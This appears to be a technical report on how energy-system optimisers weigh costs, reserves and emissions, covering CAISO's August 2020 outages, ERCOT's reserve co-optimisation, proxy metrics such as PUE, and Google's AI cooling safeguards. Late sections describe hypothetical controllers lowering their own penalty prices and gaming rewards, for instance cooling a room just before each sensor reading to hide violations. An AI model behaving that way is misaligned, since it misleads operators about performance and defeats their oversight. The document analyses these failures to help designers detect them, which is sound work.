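The carbon price and the reserve penalty express different aims in dollars, so they can be added into a weighted sum. A weighted sum always gives an answer and treats a harm consistently. If emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $40, the program makes every reduction that costs less than $40 a tonne and none that costs more. Reinforcement learning usually needs a single number as its reward, so designers often turn limits into penalties when training controllers too. A controller trained with the $10 penalty would tend to learn to run short of reserve.

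The weakness of a weighted sum is that its weights do not guarantee which measure the program will use first. In CAISO's day-ahead market, the penalty was $5,000 per megawatt for overloading a line and $1,800 per megawatt for cutting scheduled Californian demand. The program could still choose to overload the line, because cutting 1 MW of demand may relieve the line by only 0.2 MW. Removing a 1 MW overload would then take 5 MW of cuts, at $9,000, which is more than the $5,000 penalty for the overload. That choice may well be sensible, but few people would expect it from reading the list of penalties.

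Hard limits are easy to check, and the optimiser cannot break them to save money elsewhere. They suit physical constraints, such as a generator's maximum output, and the few outcomes that nobody would accept at any price. If there are too many hard limits, there may be no solution that satisfies them all.

With a strict priority order, the program solves the problem in stages. It first minimises unmet demand and adds the result as a constraint, then does the same for the reserve shortfall, and only then minimises cost. In the example, this would keep all 80 MW of reserve at any carbon price. The drawback is that the program accepts any loss on a lower-ranked aim for even a tiny gain on a higher one. If emissions ranked above cost, it would avoid a tonne of emissions whether that cost $25 or $1,000. Solving several problems in a row also takes longer, which matters in a five-minute cycle.

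These methods work best in combination. A designer can keep hard limits for the few cases that need them, apply a strict order to the major groups of customers and safety margins, and use weights for trade-offs within each group. Markets have often used weights for nearly everything and tried to choose them to reproduce a strict order. Kristov (2008), in *Parameter Tuning for Uneconomic Adjustments in the MRTU Market Optimizations*, calls this "tuning". CAISO's *Setting Parameter Values Uneconomic Adjustments in MRTU Market Optimizations* recommends day-ahead values that match the sequence of priorities in CAISO's tariff, the market's formal rulebook.

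### Why the order decides who loses power first

When supply falls short, the program cuts the claims with the lowest penalties first. Fischer and colleagues give an example with 500 MW of supply, 450 MW of Californian demand and a 100 MW export at a lower penalty. The program cuts the export by 50 MW and serves all the Californian demand. If Californian demand rises to 550 MW, the program cuts the entire export before it leaves any Californian demand unserved.

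When supply cannot meet both local demand and an export, the size of the gap between their penalties hardly matters, because the program cuts whichever has the lower penalty. In August 2020, CAISO's penalties were $1,450 for demand and $1,500 for exports that had already cleared the day-ahead market. Suppose supply is 450 MW, demand is 400 MW and such an export needs 100 MW. The program's schedule leaves 50 MW of local demand unserved, because this adds $72,500 in penalties, while cutting the export would add $75,000. Swapping the two penalties would leave the neighbouring grid 50 MW short instead.

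### California, August 2020

On 14 and 15 August 2020, during a heatwave across the western United States, CAISO ordered utilities to cut customers off because the whole system was short of supply. It had last done so in 2001. It called for about 1,000 MW of cuts on the first evening and 500 MW on the second. The second order lasted 20 minutes, until wind output rose by more than 500 MW, according to FERC's *California Heat Events Inquiry Presentation* (2020).

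California requires its utilities to contract for generating capacity in advance. An export could rank equally with Californian demand if its seller named capacity outside those contracts to support it, but other exports were supposed to rank lower. Fischer and colleagues list the penalties, which show how the ranking changed from one process to the next.

| Claim on supply | Day-ahead market | Residual check, first pass | Residual check, second pass | Real time |
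|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian demand | $1,800 | $1,600 | $250 | $1,450 |
| Exports backed by other capacity | $1,800 | $1,600 | $250 | $1,450 |
| Exports without such backing | $1,150 | $1,450 | $250 | $1,150 |
| Exports that had cleared the day-ahead market | – | – | – | $1,500 |

The trouble began when buyers bid for too little power in the day-ahead market. The *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* (2020), a joint report by the operator, CAISO, and two state energy agencies, CPUC and CEC, found that they had bid for only 43,416 MW for the peak hour on 14 August. Actual demand reached 46,802 MW, and the gap was similar the next day. Because the bids understated demand, the market appeared to have power to spare and accepted all the exports, whatever their priority.

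The agencies also blame virtual bids, which are financial offers to sell power a day ahead and buy it back in real time without generating any. These can make supply look more plentiful than it is. *Report on system and market conditions, issues and performance* (2020), by CAISO's independent Department of Market Monitoring, only partly supports this explanation. The department reran the market without the virtual bids and found that those on 14 August had mainly helped more Californian demand to clear. On 15 August, virtual purchases exceeded virtual sales in the evening.

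A later step should have caught the problem. After the day-ahead market, CAISO runs a residual check that discards virtual bids and replaces the buyers' figures with its own demand forecast. The first pass of this check cut the exports that physical supply could not support. The second pass, meant to produce realistic prices, capped every penalty at $250, which removed the order of priority among them. The resulting schedule showed a shortage but kept the exports. CAISO had used the second pass for its final schedules since a 2014 software change intended to make prices and schedules consistent.

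Exports that had cleared the day-ahead market then entered the real-time market with a penalty price of $1,500, above the $1,450 for Californian demand. An export without backing therefore moved from below local customers to above them during the process. The Department of Market Monitoring's chart shows different penalty values for these exports, but it also places them above local demand. In each of the three hours with power cuts, close to 3,000 MW of these exports outranked local demand. CAISO curtailed only about 90 MW of exports on the first day and 30 MW on the second.

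The exports were protected because neighbouring grids had bought this power a day ahead and were relying on it in the same heatwave. Cutting it at short notice could have spread the emergency to those grids.

The ranking alone does not explain the outages, even though the exports were larger than the cuts. Some imports into California were possible only because exports were flowing the other way on the same lines. Neighbours also sent power back through a shared real-time market, averaging about 1,500 MW in the peak hours of the first day and 550 MW in those of the second. They might have withheld emergency help if California had cut them off. The agencies also found that plants without a Californian capacity contract were producing more than the total exports during the emergencies. Both reports conclude that there was no single root cause, and the Department of Market Monitoring considers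 the state's capacity requirements the most important thing to fix. T&D World's *CAISO, CPUC, CEC Issue Final Report* notes that the final analysis in January 2021 confirmed the preliminary findings.

From 5 September, CAISO used the first pass of the residual check for its schedules and gave exports day-ahead priority only up to the amount that this check supported. Another heatwave arrived that weekend. Scheduled exports in real time were as much as 1,500 MW below the day-ahead amounts. CAISO cut off no customers, although contracted capacity alone would not have met the evening peak. The Department of Market Monitoring believes the change played a key role. Other conditions differed between the two heatwaves, so the evidence that the change helped is reasonable but not conclusive.

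### Texas: reserves outside the real-time optimisation

California's penalties were in the wrong order, whereas the real-time program in Texas could not trade off energy against reserves at all. Until December 2025, ERCOT assigned reserves before real time, and the five-minute dispatch took those assignments as given.

The example of the coal and gas plants shows what this can cost. Suppose the system needs only 60 MW of reserve. The day before, demand is forecast at 180 MW, which would leave the coal plant 20 MW to spare, so the operator assigns 20 MW of reserve to the coal plant and 40 MW to the gas plant. Demand turns out to be 250 MW. The coal plant has to stay at 180 MW to keep its 20 MW in reserve, and the hour costs $6,050. If a program could reassign the reserve, it would put all 60 MW on the gas plant and run the coal plant at 200 MW, and the hour would cost $5,750. The fixed assignment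 therefore costs about 5 percent more for the same amount of reserve.

ERCOT's *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B)* (2025) traces the remedy to 2017, when the Texas regulator asked ERCOT and the independent market monitor to study joint optimisation of energy and reserves. The new design went live on 5 December 2025. It also represents each battery as a single device, and ERCOT says it accounts better for how much charge each has left.

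ERCOT (2026) projected wholesale market savings of more than $1 billion a year, but customers can pay less without the system using fewer resources. If the price in a 250 MW system falls by $5 per MWh, customers pay $1,250 less an hour even if the same plants burn the same fuel. Part of any such saving is a transfer from generators to customers, which may be welcome but does not make the dispatch more efficient.

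Early changes are in the expected direction. ERCOT sometimes orders a plant to run for reliability when the market has not scheduled it. *Commercial Markets Update* (Collins, 2026), an ERCOT board presentation, reports that these orders increased in 2025 but fell considerably after the launch. ERCOT (2026) had already recorded a sharp drop between November and December. *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program* (Drake, 2026) states that the design is delivering the benefits ERCOT expected. These are the operator's own assessments, and they cover only a few months. *RTC+B, 60 Days Later in ERCOT* (Grid Status, 2026) describes the market as almost entirely smooth until Winter Storm Fern in late January, so there were few hours in which the design could fail.

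The grid withstood the storm, but reserves became expensive. Average day-ahead reserve prices peaked at over $100 per megawatt per hour, according to ESS News' *Winter Storm Fern*. Market participants told Energy Risk that summer's high demand would be the real test (*Ercot reforms ace winter but Iran conflict and summer pose bigger test*).

After six months, the data company Yes Energy found that day-ahead reserve prices were generally lower than before the change, except for non-spinning reserve, which comes from slower resources that may not be running yet. Yes Energy cites a December 2025 report in which the market monitor found that ERCOT was buying more of this reserve than planned. The monitor attributed this partly to rules on how long a resource must be able to sustain its output, and partly to the demand curves for reserve. If a curve still assigns value to an extra megawatt after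 the planned amount has been bought, the program will buy that megawatt whenever it costs less than that value. This is the opposite error to the $10 penalty, which made the optimiser buy too little. Drake expects further consultation on some of the parameters.

A firmer estimate of the savings will need a longer comparison. The *ERCOT Wholesale Electricity Market Monthly Report* (2026), by the market monitor Potomac Economics, tracks the cost of reserves per megawatt-hour of demand, which is a better basis than a few weeks of prices. But a lower figure might also reflect mild weather, cheaper gas or new batteries.

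### Who has the authority to choose

In a shortage, penalty prices determine which customers lose power. In California, the authority to set them is split. The tariff, which the federal regulator must approve, gives the order of priorities for the day-ahead and real-time markets. Most of the values that implement this order are in CAISO's manual, which CAISO can change after a round of comments. CAISO's *Parameter Tuning Uneconomic Adjustments in MRTU Market Optimization* (2008) planned a similar split from the start, with the values for the pricing pass in the manual and those for the scheduling pass in an operating procedure.

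The gaps in this arrangement coincided with the failures of August 2020. Fischer and colleagues note that the tariff set no priorities for the residual check. They also note that the market used a $1,500 value for exports already cleared, which the manual did not list. This value placed those exports above local demand, but it did not appear in the published rules.

CAISO made the September correction as an emergency change to the manual, with comments to follow. This was probably right with another heatwave approaching, but it shifted the risk of a shortage from Californian customers towards those in neighbouring states, who had no vote. CAISO also uses the same route for less urgent changes. The revision log in its *Business Practice Manual Market Operations* records a 2022 update to the penalties for exceeding transmission limits.

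It would be better if a public authority set the order of priorities and engineers chose the penalty prices. The engineers would then have to show that the prices reproduce that order in every pass of the software. Publishing the prices regularly also helps. *Markets Protocols Version 1.0* (2026), the rules of another market, has separate sections on setting these values, which it calls "violation relaxation limits", and on reporting them each year.

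The owner of a battery or building normally sets the objective alone. This is reasonable as long as the effects stay on the owner's side of the meter, but often they do not. Running a battery to earn the most money, for example, may raise emissions elsewhere on the grid.

A controller that improves itself should not be able to change its own penalty prices. In the coal and gas example, a penalty of $20 per megawatt results in the full 80 MW of reserve and a total cost of $6,050 an hour. Lowering the penalty to $10 leaves the system with 20 MW less reserve, but the total cost, including the penalty charge, falls to $5,950. By the controller's own measure, the change saves $100 an hour.

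## Harm from optimising one number: emissions, efficiency and unequal service

Even without changing its penalty prices, a controller can lower its measured cost and still fail to deliver what people want if its objective is a proxy metric, a measurable number used in place of the thing that matters. For example, an electricity bill may serve as a proxy for emissions.

Suppose an office uses its electricity bill to judge its emissions. By day, power costs $0.30 per kilowatt-hour, and gas plants meet any extra demand, emitting 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. At night, power costs $0.15, and coal plants meet extra demand, emitting 1.0 kg. In past years, staff could lower the bill only by using less power, so emissions fell when the bill did. A controller can also move demand from day to night. Using 100 kWh less by day saves $30 and cuts emissions by 40 kg, while moving 300 kWh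 to the night saves $45 but adds 180 kg.

The office's records would not have revealed the problem, because they contain hardly any days when someone moved demand to the night. The controller moves demand to the night because doing so lowers the bill the most. A more capable optimiser would find this option sooner and use it more fully.

The number being optimised can be wrong in several ways, and each needs a different fix. It may leave out a cost, as the bill leaves out emissions. It may count only costs inside some boundary, so that moving a cost outside it looks like a saving. Or it may be an average when the decision depends on the effect of one more unit of demand.

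### Batteries run for profit

A battery run for profit buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. It burns no fuel, so while operating it affects emissions only through other power stations, which generate more when it charges and less when it discharges. It also loses some energy as heat. With a round-trip efficiency of 85 percent, it returns 0.85 MWh for each MWh it takes in.

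| The battery charges from | It displaces | Emissions added by charging | Emissions avoided by discharging | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, 1.0 t/MWh | Gas, 0.4 t/MWh | 1.00 t | 0.34 t | +0.66 t |
| Gas, 0.4 t/MWh | Gas, 0.4 t/MWh | 0.40 t | 0.34 t | +0.06 t |
| Gas, 0.4 t/MWh | Older gas plant, 0.6 t/MWh | 0.40 t | 0.51 t | −0.11 t |
| Solar power that would go to waste | Gas, 0.4 t/MWh | 0 t | 0.34 t | −0.34 t |

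A cycle cuts emissions only if

emission rate when charging < efficiency × emission rate when discharging

In the coal example, energy losses cause only 0.06 of the 0.66 tonnes of added emissions. The rest comes from replacing gas power with coal power, so even a battery with no losses would add 0.6 tonnes. The trade is still profitable because, at the earlier prices of $20 per megawatt-hour for coal and $35 for gas, charging costs $20 and discharging earns $29.75.

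Hittinger and Azevedo (2015) examined how often this would happen in the United States. According to Scientific American's *Study Indicates Bulk Energy Storage Would Increase Total U.S. Electricity System Emissions*, they modelled how a storage plant would respond to prices in several regions, then used data on which generators react to changes in demand to work out which generators would charge the plant and which it would displace. The plant typically charged from coal and displaced gas. Only storage with no losses, which no real battery achieves, could have reduced emissions. Wind and solar farms rarely supplied the extra energy because they were nearly always producing all they could already.

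That study used data from 2009 to 2011, when American grids burned far more coal, and the result does not carry over to every grid. *The Unintended Carbon Impacts of Large-Scale Electricity Storage* (Dupont, Heijmans-Kuryatnikova and colleagues, 2026) modelled profit-seeking storage in the Dutch market in two years with different fuel prices. All five types it tested cut emissions in 2019. In 2022, some cut emissions and others raised them. Gas was consistently more expensive than coal that year, which encouraged storing coal power to replace gas power, but there was also more surplus renewable power to store.

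Hydrogen storage achieved the largest emissions reduction in 2022, even though it returned only 37.5 percent of the energy it stored. At the prices in the example above, it would pay $20 for coal power and earn about $13, so it would not make the trade. Because of its energy losses, it traded mainly when price gaps were large, such as when it could store renewable power that would otherwise have gone to waste. A more efficient battery can raise emissions more because it can profit from more trades, including dirty ones. Hydrogen storage made few dirty trades, but their emissions per unit of energy were up to nearly three times those of the dirtiest generator. The main analysis assumes that every company bids its true costs, and ignores how slowly some plants change their output.

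One repair is to put emissions into the battery's own objective. Arciniegas and Hittinger, in *Tradeoffs between revenue and emissions in energy storage operation*, chose schedules that maximise

Σ (Pₜ + V × Mₜ) × Eₜ

Pₜ is the price in hour t, and Mₜ is the marginal emissions rate, the extra emissions from using one more megawatt-hour in that hour. Eₜ is the energy sold, which is negative while the battery charges. The emissions term has a plus sign because selling energy avoids emissions at other plants, while charging adds them. V is a "carbon value" used only to decide when the battery charges and sells, and nobody pays it. In the coal example, the trade earns $9.75 and adds 0.66 tonnes of emissions, so any V above about $15 per tonne would stop it.

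The model covered 22 regions of the American grid, using prices from 2014. In many regions, the battery could cut the emissions it caused by 25 to 50 percent for a loss of 1 to 5 percent of its revenue. The cuts cost little because a battery run only for revenue makes many cycles that earn very little, and the model dropped these first. A real battery would probably do somewhat worse, since the model chose its schedules with the whole year's prices known in advance.

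The same change may cost far more in homes. Abdulla, Hanna and colleagues modelled home batteries in the service areas of 16 large American utilities and found that running the batteries to minimise household bills mostly raised emissions. Running them to minimise emissions instead cut the average household's emissions by 2.2 to 6.4 percent, at an implied cost of $180 to $5,160 per tonne.

### What California measured

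California's Self-Generation Incentive Program (SGIP) subsidises batteries in homes and businesses, and one of its main aims is to cut greenhouse gas emissions. CPUC's *2016 SGIP Advanced Energy Storage Impact Evaluation* found that the batteries reduced peak demand and probably lowered customers' bills, but did not meet the greenhouse gas goal. The consultancy E3 (2018), which carried out the next evaluation with Itron, found a net increase in emissions for the second year in a row. It blamed the electricity tariffs, because customers ran their batteries to save as much money as possible and the tariffs did not reflect what the grid needed.

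In August 2019, the CPUC ordered the programme to publish a marginal emissions signal and set emission rules for the batteries. The results then improved. The table combines figures from Verdant Associates' *2023 SGIP Impact Evaluation* (2025) with figures a Verdant consultant gave in a webinar, as reported by the trade site Utility Dive. The 2023 figure for all batteries is the total saving of 19,094 tonnes divided by the programme's battery capacity.

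| Year | Home batteries | Other batteries | All batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.3 kg | – | – |
| 2020 | 10.7 kg | Emissions rose | 2.3 kg |
| 2022 | 16 kg | 3.5 kg | 9.8 kg |
| 2023 | 17.3 kg | 5.1 kg | About 11 kg |

*Emissions avoided per kilowatt-hour of battery capacity in the year.*

It's hard to say how much of this improvement the signal caused. Home batteries were already cutting emissions in 2019, before stricter rules began for new projects with applications from April 2020. By the end of 2023, about 99 percent of the home batteries in Verdant's sample were paired with solar panels. A federal tax credit had also required paired batteries to take at least 75 percent of their energy from the panels or another renewable source on site. Utility Dive lists other influences, including larger differences between peak and off-peak prices and a minimum amount of cycling.

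Solar charging seems to have had the largest effect on emissions. Home batteries that charged from their own panels avoided over 19 kg of emissions per kilowatt-hour of capacity in 2023. Standalone home batteries, which mostly charged overnight, added 5 kg. Some batteries with panels also charged overnight, perhaps because their owners had a cheap night tariff meant for electric cars, and these added 2 kg. A tariff that encourages one clean technology can thus raise emissions from another. Verdant recommends that the CPUC consider requiring standalone batteries to follow the emissions signal or real-time prices.

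The savings also depend on the model behind the signal. WattTime, the non-profit that produces the signal, also supplied the marginal emissions figures that Verdant used to calculate the savings. If these figures are wrong for certain hours, a battery that follows the signal will operate on the same error, and the error will be counted as a success in the evaluation.

Verdant also calculated what the home batteries could have achieved in 2022 under different objectives. Utility Dive reports the results, again per kilowatt-hour of capacity.

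| Objective | Emissions avoided | Utility cost saved | Customer's bill saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual operation | 16 kg | $26 | – |
| Lowest customer bill | 29 kg | – | $21 |
| Lowest utility cost | 54 kg | $108 | $14 |
| Lowest emissions | 56 kg | $48 | $13 |

Minimising the utility's cost would have achieved 96 percent of the possible cut in emissions, so cost was a good proxy for emissions here. This is partly because California's midday solar power is both cheap and clean, and partly because the utility's calculated costs already include charges for greenhouse gases. On a grid where the cheapest power comes from coal, the same objective could easily raise emissions. Even in California, minimising emissions would have achieved only 44 percent of the possible saving in utility costs. Neither objective was best for customers, because minimising their own bills would have saved them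 $7 to $8 more.

### What the boundary leaves out

Even a correct calculation of a battery's operating emissions leaves out the emissions from making it. *Private and External Costs and Benefits of Replacing High-Emitting Peaker Plants* includes them for batteries that would replace American power stations used mainly at peak times. With the current mix of generation, life-cycle emissions rose for every battery examined. Manufacturing and replacing the batteries accounted for a substantial part of the increase. The rest came from charging, which caused more emissions elsewhere on the grid than discharging avoided.

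Data centres have a similar problem with their best-known measure of efficiency, power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total power of the facility ÷ power of the computing equipment

A data centre that draws 1,300 kW, of which 1,000 kW goes to the servers, has a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.30. The ideal value is 1, which would mean that cooling, lighting and electrical losses used no power. A PUE target makes sense if the servers' power stays the same, because any fall in PUE then saves energy. But the servers' power can change, because it includes the fans inside them.

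Suppose a controller lets the supply air get warmer. The cooling plant then uses 40 kW less, but the server fans speed up to keep the chips cool. Fan power rises with roughly the cube of fan speed, so running 20 percent faster takes about 73 percent more power. The table compares two possible outcomes for the same computing work.

| | Computing equipment | Cooling and other | Total | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
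| Before | 1,000 kW | 300 kW | 1,300 kW | 1.30 |
| Fans use 10 kW more | 1,010 kW | 260 kW | 1,270 kW | 1.26 |
| Fans use 50 kW more | 1,050 kW | 260 kW | 1,310 kW | 1.25 |

The last option uses the most electricity but has the lowest PUE. The extra fan power counts as computing power, so it raises both the total and the figure the total is divided by. A controller trained to minimise PUE would therefore choose a change that wastes 10 kW over one that saves 30 kW.

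PUE can also rise when a facility saves energy. If the operator switches off idle servers that draw 200 kW, and cooling falls by 30 kW as a result, total power drops from 1,300 to 1,070 kW. PUE rises to 1.34 because the fixed overheads now serve fewer servers. A better objective is the total energy needed for a given amount of computing work, if someone can define that work. If the work varies too much, the controller can minimise total facility power while keeping the servers' temperature and speed within fixed limits.

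PUE does not count water use. Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water, which takes much less electricity than running chillers alone. Evaporating a litre removes about 0.68 kWh of heat, so a data centre with 1,000 kW of computing equipment would evaporate roughly 1,500 litres an hour if it removed all that heat this way. If this saves 150 kW of chiller power, PUE falls by 0.15, which looks like a large gain, but the site uses about 36,000 more litres of water a day.

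The water saved at power stations offsets part of this. If the local power station evaporates 2 litres for each kilowatt-hour it generates, saving 150 kWh avoids 300 litres, so net water use rises by 1,200 litres an hour, or 8 litres for every kilowatt-hour saved. That may be worthwhile beside a large river but not in a desert in August. Operators can also track water usage effectiveness, the litres used on site per kilowatt-hour of computing, but this measure omits the electricity used for cooling. A controller could improve it by switching off the evaporative cooling and running the chillers harder, which would use more electricity and possibly more water at the power station. To balance the two sensibly, the controller needs both electricity and water in its objective, with water valued according to local scarcity.

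### Average and marginal emissions

An objective that includes emissions can still lead to the wrong action if it uses the wrong measure of them. This matters for carbon-aware computing, which moves computing jobs to times or places with cleaner electricity, and for programs that schedule car charging in a similar way. The average emissions rate is a region's total emissions divided by its total generation, while the marginal rate is the change in emissions for each extra unit of electricity used.

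Suppose two regions each generate 100 MWh in an hour. The first gets 80 MWh from hydropower and 20 MWh from gas, which emits 0.4 t/MWh and meets any extra demand. The second gets 70 MWh from coal, which emits 1.0 t/MWh, and 30 MWh from wind. The second region could generate more wind power but can't use it, because its coal plants cannot reduce their output any further.

| | Average rate | Marginal rate |
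|---|---|---|
| Hydropower and gas | 0.08 t/MWh | 0.4 t/MWh |
| Coal and surplus wind | 0.70 t/MWh | 0 t/MWh |

Moving 10 MWh of computing from the coal region to the hydropower region adds 4 tonnes of emissions, because gas plants in the hydropower region increase their output while more wind power is wasted in the coal region. A controller that uses average emissions rates will still make the move and report a saving of 6.2 tonnes.

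Real hydropower regions can behave like the one in this example. WattTime's *Why hydro-dominated grids can have surprisingly high marginal emissions rates* explains that a reservoir holds a limited amount of water, so using more electricity usually doesn't increase total hydropower generation. Water released this afternoon to meet extra demand is not available next week, when another plant may have to run instead.

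It is fairly settled that decisions about moving demand should use marginal rates. *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (2026), which covers sending language-model requests to data centres in different regions, calls them the correct basis and argues that averages systematically misjudge the effect. It also cites the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used standard for corporate emissions accounting, which recommends marginal rates for actions that change electricity use. *Ichnos+* (2026), a method for estimating the emissions of scientific computing, agrees in theory but notes that average rates are easier to obtain and are the ones used in accounting.

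Average emission rates suit accounting because users' shares sum to the region's total emissions. Applying the average rate to every user in the hydropower region gives 8 tonnes for the hour, which is what the region emits. Applying the marginal rate would give 40 tonnes, five times as much. A company can therefore reasonably use average rates for its annual report and marginal rates to schedule its computing jobs, although the two may seem to contradict each other.

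The dispute is over whether marginal emissions rates can be estimated well enough. *Let's Wait Awhile* (2021), an early study of delaying computing jobs to save emissions, used average rates because it considered the available marginal data too uncertain, and noted that Google's load-shifting system did the same. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025) compared the two signals on 20 and 27 January 2023. The average signal followed a similar pattern on both days, while the marginal signal differed considerably. The marginal signal would be much harder for a day-ahead scheduler to predict.

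In *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity*, Wiesner and Kao (2025) go further and argue for abandoning the metric. Nobody can observe which plant responds to a small change in demand, because the response depends on markets, network limits and many separate decisions. Providers therefore estimate marginal intensity with models, which can give very different results, and there is no observed value to check them against. WattTime itself acknowledges that marginal emissions cannot be measured directly. Electricity Maps, another large supplier of emissions data, has stopped supporting marginal figures, though it accepts that they may have a future outside corporate accounting.

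Wiesner and Kao would rather publish the amount of surplus power. Their example is a grid where coal plants that are slow to adjust their output produce more than customers need in the early morning. A signal based on coal's emissions rate would discourage consumption, even though using the surplus would add no emissions. This is a fair criticism of signals that look up the emissions rate of the marginal plant. It is a weaker criticism of marginal signals in general, because a correctly calculated marginal figure would be zero during a true surplus.

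Wiesner and Kao's point about quantity is stronger. A marginal rate is accurate only for small changes. If 20 MW of solar power is going to waste, the signal shows zero, but if a data centre moves 50 MW of demand to that hour, gas plants have to supply the other 30 MW, which adds 12 tonnes of emissions. The error grows if many controllers respond to the same signal at once. Some grid operators, including California's, already publish how much renewable power they turn away. But this figure doesn't help in the many hours without a surplus, when a controller may still have to choose between coal and gas. They also concede that averages hide how the grid operates and that some kind of marginal signal is necessary.

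An uncertain estimate of marginal emissions can still be good enough for some decisions. If each estimate may be wrong by up to 0.2 t/MWh, the estimates cannot show whether a gas plant at 0.40 is cleaner than one at 0.45, but they can distinguish an hour of coal from an hour of surplus wind. A cautious controller would move demand only when the estimated difference exceeds the combined error of 0.4 t/MWh. Otherwise it will tend to choose the hours whose emissions it has underestimated the most, for the same reason that an optimiser overestimates its savings.

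### Who loses power or comfort

Totals and averages also hide how a controller distributes harm. Suppose a utility can switch off electric heating in 100 homes on a cold evening and needs to cut demand by 120 kW for an hour. Twenty of the homes are old and draughty, and their heaters draw 6 kW each. The other 80 are well insulated, and their heaters draw 2 kW each. Without heating, an old home loses heat three times as fast, so it cools by 3°C in the hour, while a well-insulated one cools by 1°C. The utility pays $5 to each household it interrupts.

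| Option | Homes interrupted | Payments | Average cooling over all 100 homes | Worst cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old homes only | 20 | $100 | 0.6°C | 3°C |
| Newer homes only | 60 | $300 | 0.6°C | 1°C |

A controller that minimises payments will switch off the old homes every time. Adding average comfort to the objective would not change this, because the average is the same for both options. Over ten such evenings, the same 20 households would have all ten interruptions, and they may well be the households least able to afford better insulation.

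The remedy is to limit the effect on any single household. A hard limit of 1°C would raise the payments to $300, so protecting the old homes would cost $200 an evening. The utility could also limit how often it interrupts each home and exempt people with medical needs.

RAND warns that an AI system might divert energy away from older, less efficient homes if that improved the grid's performance. RAND does not present a case in which this has happened.

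Suppose one crew has two repairs to make after a storm, each taking two hours. One would reconnect 1,000 customers and the other 20. Starting with the larger group leaves customers without power for a total of 2,080 customer-hours, compared with 4,040 if the crew starts with the smaller. The larger group should normally go first. But if the controller counts only customers, a nursing home on the smaller line counts as one customer, and people at the end of long rural lines will tend to come last after each storm.

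Owens, the founder of the platform AIxEnergy, gives a similar example in an opinion article. A controller that restores power to maximise economic output might reconnect large warehouses before nursing homes. He also describes planning software that forecasts low demand in a poor district because people there have used little electricity, which leads the utility to invest too little there. Past use is a poor measure of need if poverty or bad connections kept it low. Owens claims such problems are already entering real grid operations, but he names no specific case, so his examples are best read as descriptions of what could plausibly happen.

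Measured data show that California's battery subsidies affected ratepayers unequally, though in money rather than lost power. Ratepayers without batteries have helped pay for the programme. Verdant reports incentives of $180 to $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, while home batteries saved the utilities about $17 per kilowatt-hour in 2023, or $170 over ten years at the same rate. Part of the subsidy is therefore a transfer to battery owners. The CPUC responded in 2017 by reserving a quarter of the storage funds for low-income housing and disadvantaged communities. In 2019 it added a budget for vulnerable households and critical services in areas at high risk of wildfire.

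### When a learned controller exploits its reward

A controller trained by reinforcement learning sometimes raises its reward in a way its designers did not intend, which researchers call reward exploitation or reward hacking. The examples so far involve a known alternative, such as charging from coal, but a learned controller may find one that nobody had considered.

This can happen simply because the reward stops at a set time. Arciniegas and Hittinger mention that their simulated battery always ended the year empty, because leftover energy would have been lost revenue. That was a conventional optimiser, and one empty battery at the end of a year does no harm. But suppose a designer trains a learned controller in one-day episodes. Late in the evening, the battery holds 40 MWh, which it can sell for $20 per megawatt-hour now or $60 the next morning. Selling now earns $800 within the episode,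 while waiting would earn $2,400 after the episode ends, which the reward doesn't include. The controller learns to empty the battery every night, and the grid starts each morning without its reserve. Giving the stored energy a realistic value at the end of the episode removes the incentive.

A controller can also exploit gaps between sensor readings. If the reward includes a penalty for each hourly reading above 27°C in a server room, a controller could let the room reach 30°C and cool it just before each reading, and the log would show no violations. Errors in a simulator can have a similar effect. If the simulated battery returns 105 percent of the energy it takes in, training will favour constant charging and discharging, which in a real battery would only waste energy and wear out the cells. These cases are hypothetical, but ordinary design mistakes could cause them.

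People respond to badly designed rewards in much the same way. SGIP pays home-battery owners up front, based largely on the capacity they install. Verdant found that about 6 percent of the home batteries paired with solar panels stayed full in case of an outage or rarely cycled, contrary to the programme's rules. These under-used batteries added to emissions.

The most useful test is to compare the reward with a measurement not used in training. For the server room, this could be the temperature recorded every minute by a second thermometer, and for a battery, the energy that passes through the utility's own meter. If the reward keeps improving but the independent measurement does not, engineers should suspect that the controller is exploiting the reward. They should not add that measurement to the reward afterwards, because the controller would then optimise it too, and they would need another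 independent measurement to check the controller.

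## Learned control of cooling in buildings and data centres

Cooling is one of the few areas of energy use where companies have let learned controllers run full-size equipment for months at a time. Results from several of these trials have been published, along with a detailed account of what went wrong in one of them.

### Google's data centres, 2016 to 2018

Google's first system only made recommendations. *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, trained a group of neural networks on past sensor data to predict a data centre's future power usage effectiveness (PUE). Two further groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the recommendations within operating limits. Staff tested the system at a working data centre by switching the recommendations on and off.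 Google reported that the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40 percent.

The same result amounted to a 15 percent cut in PUE overhead, which is all the power that does not go to the servers. For example, if servers draw 1,000 kW and the overhead is 120 kW, of which 45 kW is for cooling, a 40 percent cut in cooling saves 18 kW, which is 15 percent of the overhead but only 1.6 percent of the site's electricity.

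Operators told DeepMind that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so in 2017 Google began to let the software act directly. Google announced this in August 2018, and MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that the software was managing the cooling at several data centres by itself. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes. The software takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The software then picks the combination predicted to use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. It sends these actions to the data centre, where the local control system checks them again before carrying them out.

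Google listed eight safety mechanisms. Two apply before an action reaches the equipment. The software discards low-confidence actions, and both the cloud software and the local system check the rest. Another two run continuously, monitoring for broken constraints and maintaining communication between the cloud and the site. The other four deal with leaving AI control: automatic failover to a neutral state, a smooth transfer that avoids sudden changes, conventional rules as a backup, and a human override that takes precedence over any AI action. Google also restricted the software to a narrower operating range than the plant allowed, giving up some savings for safety.

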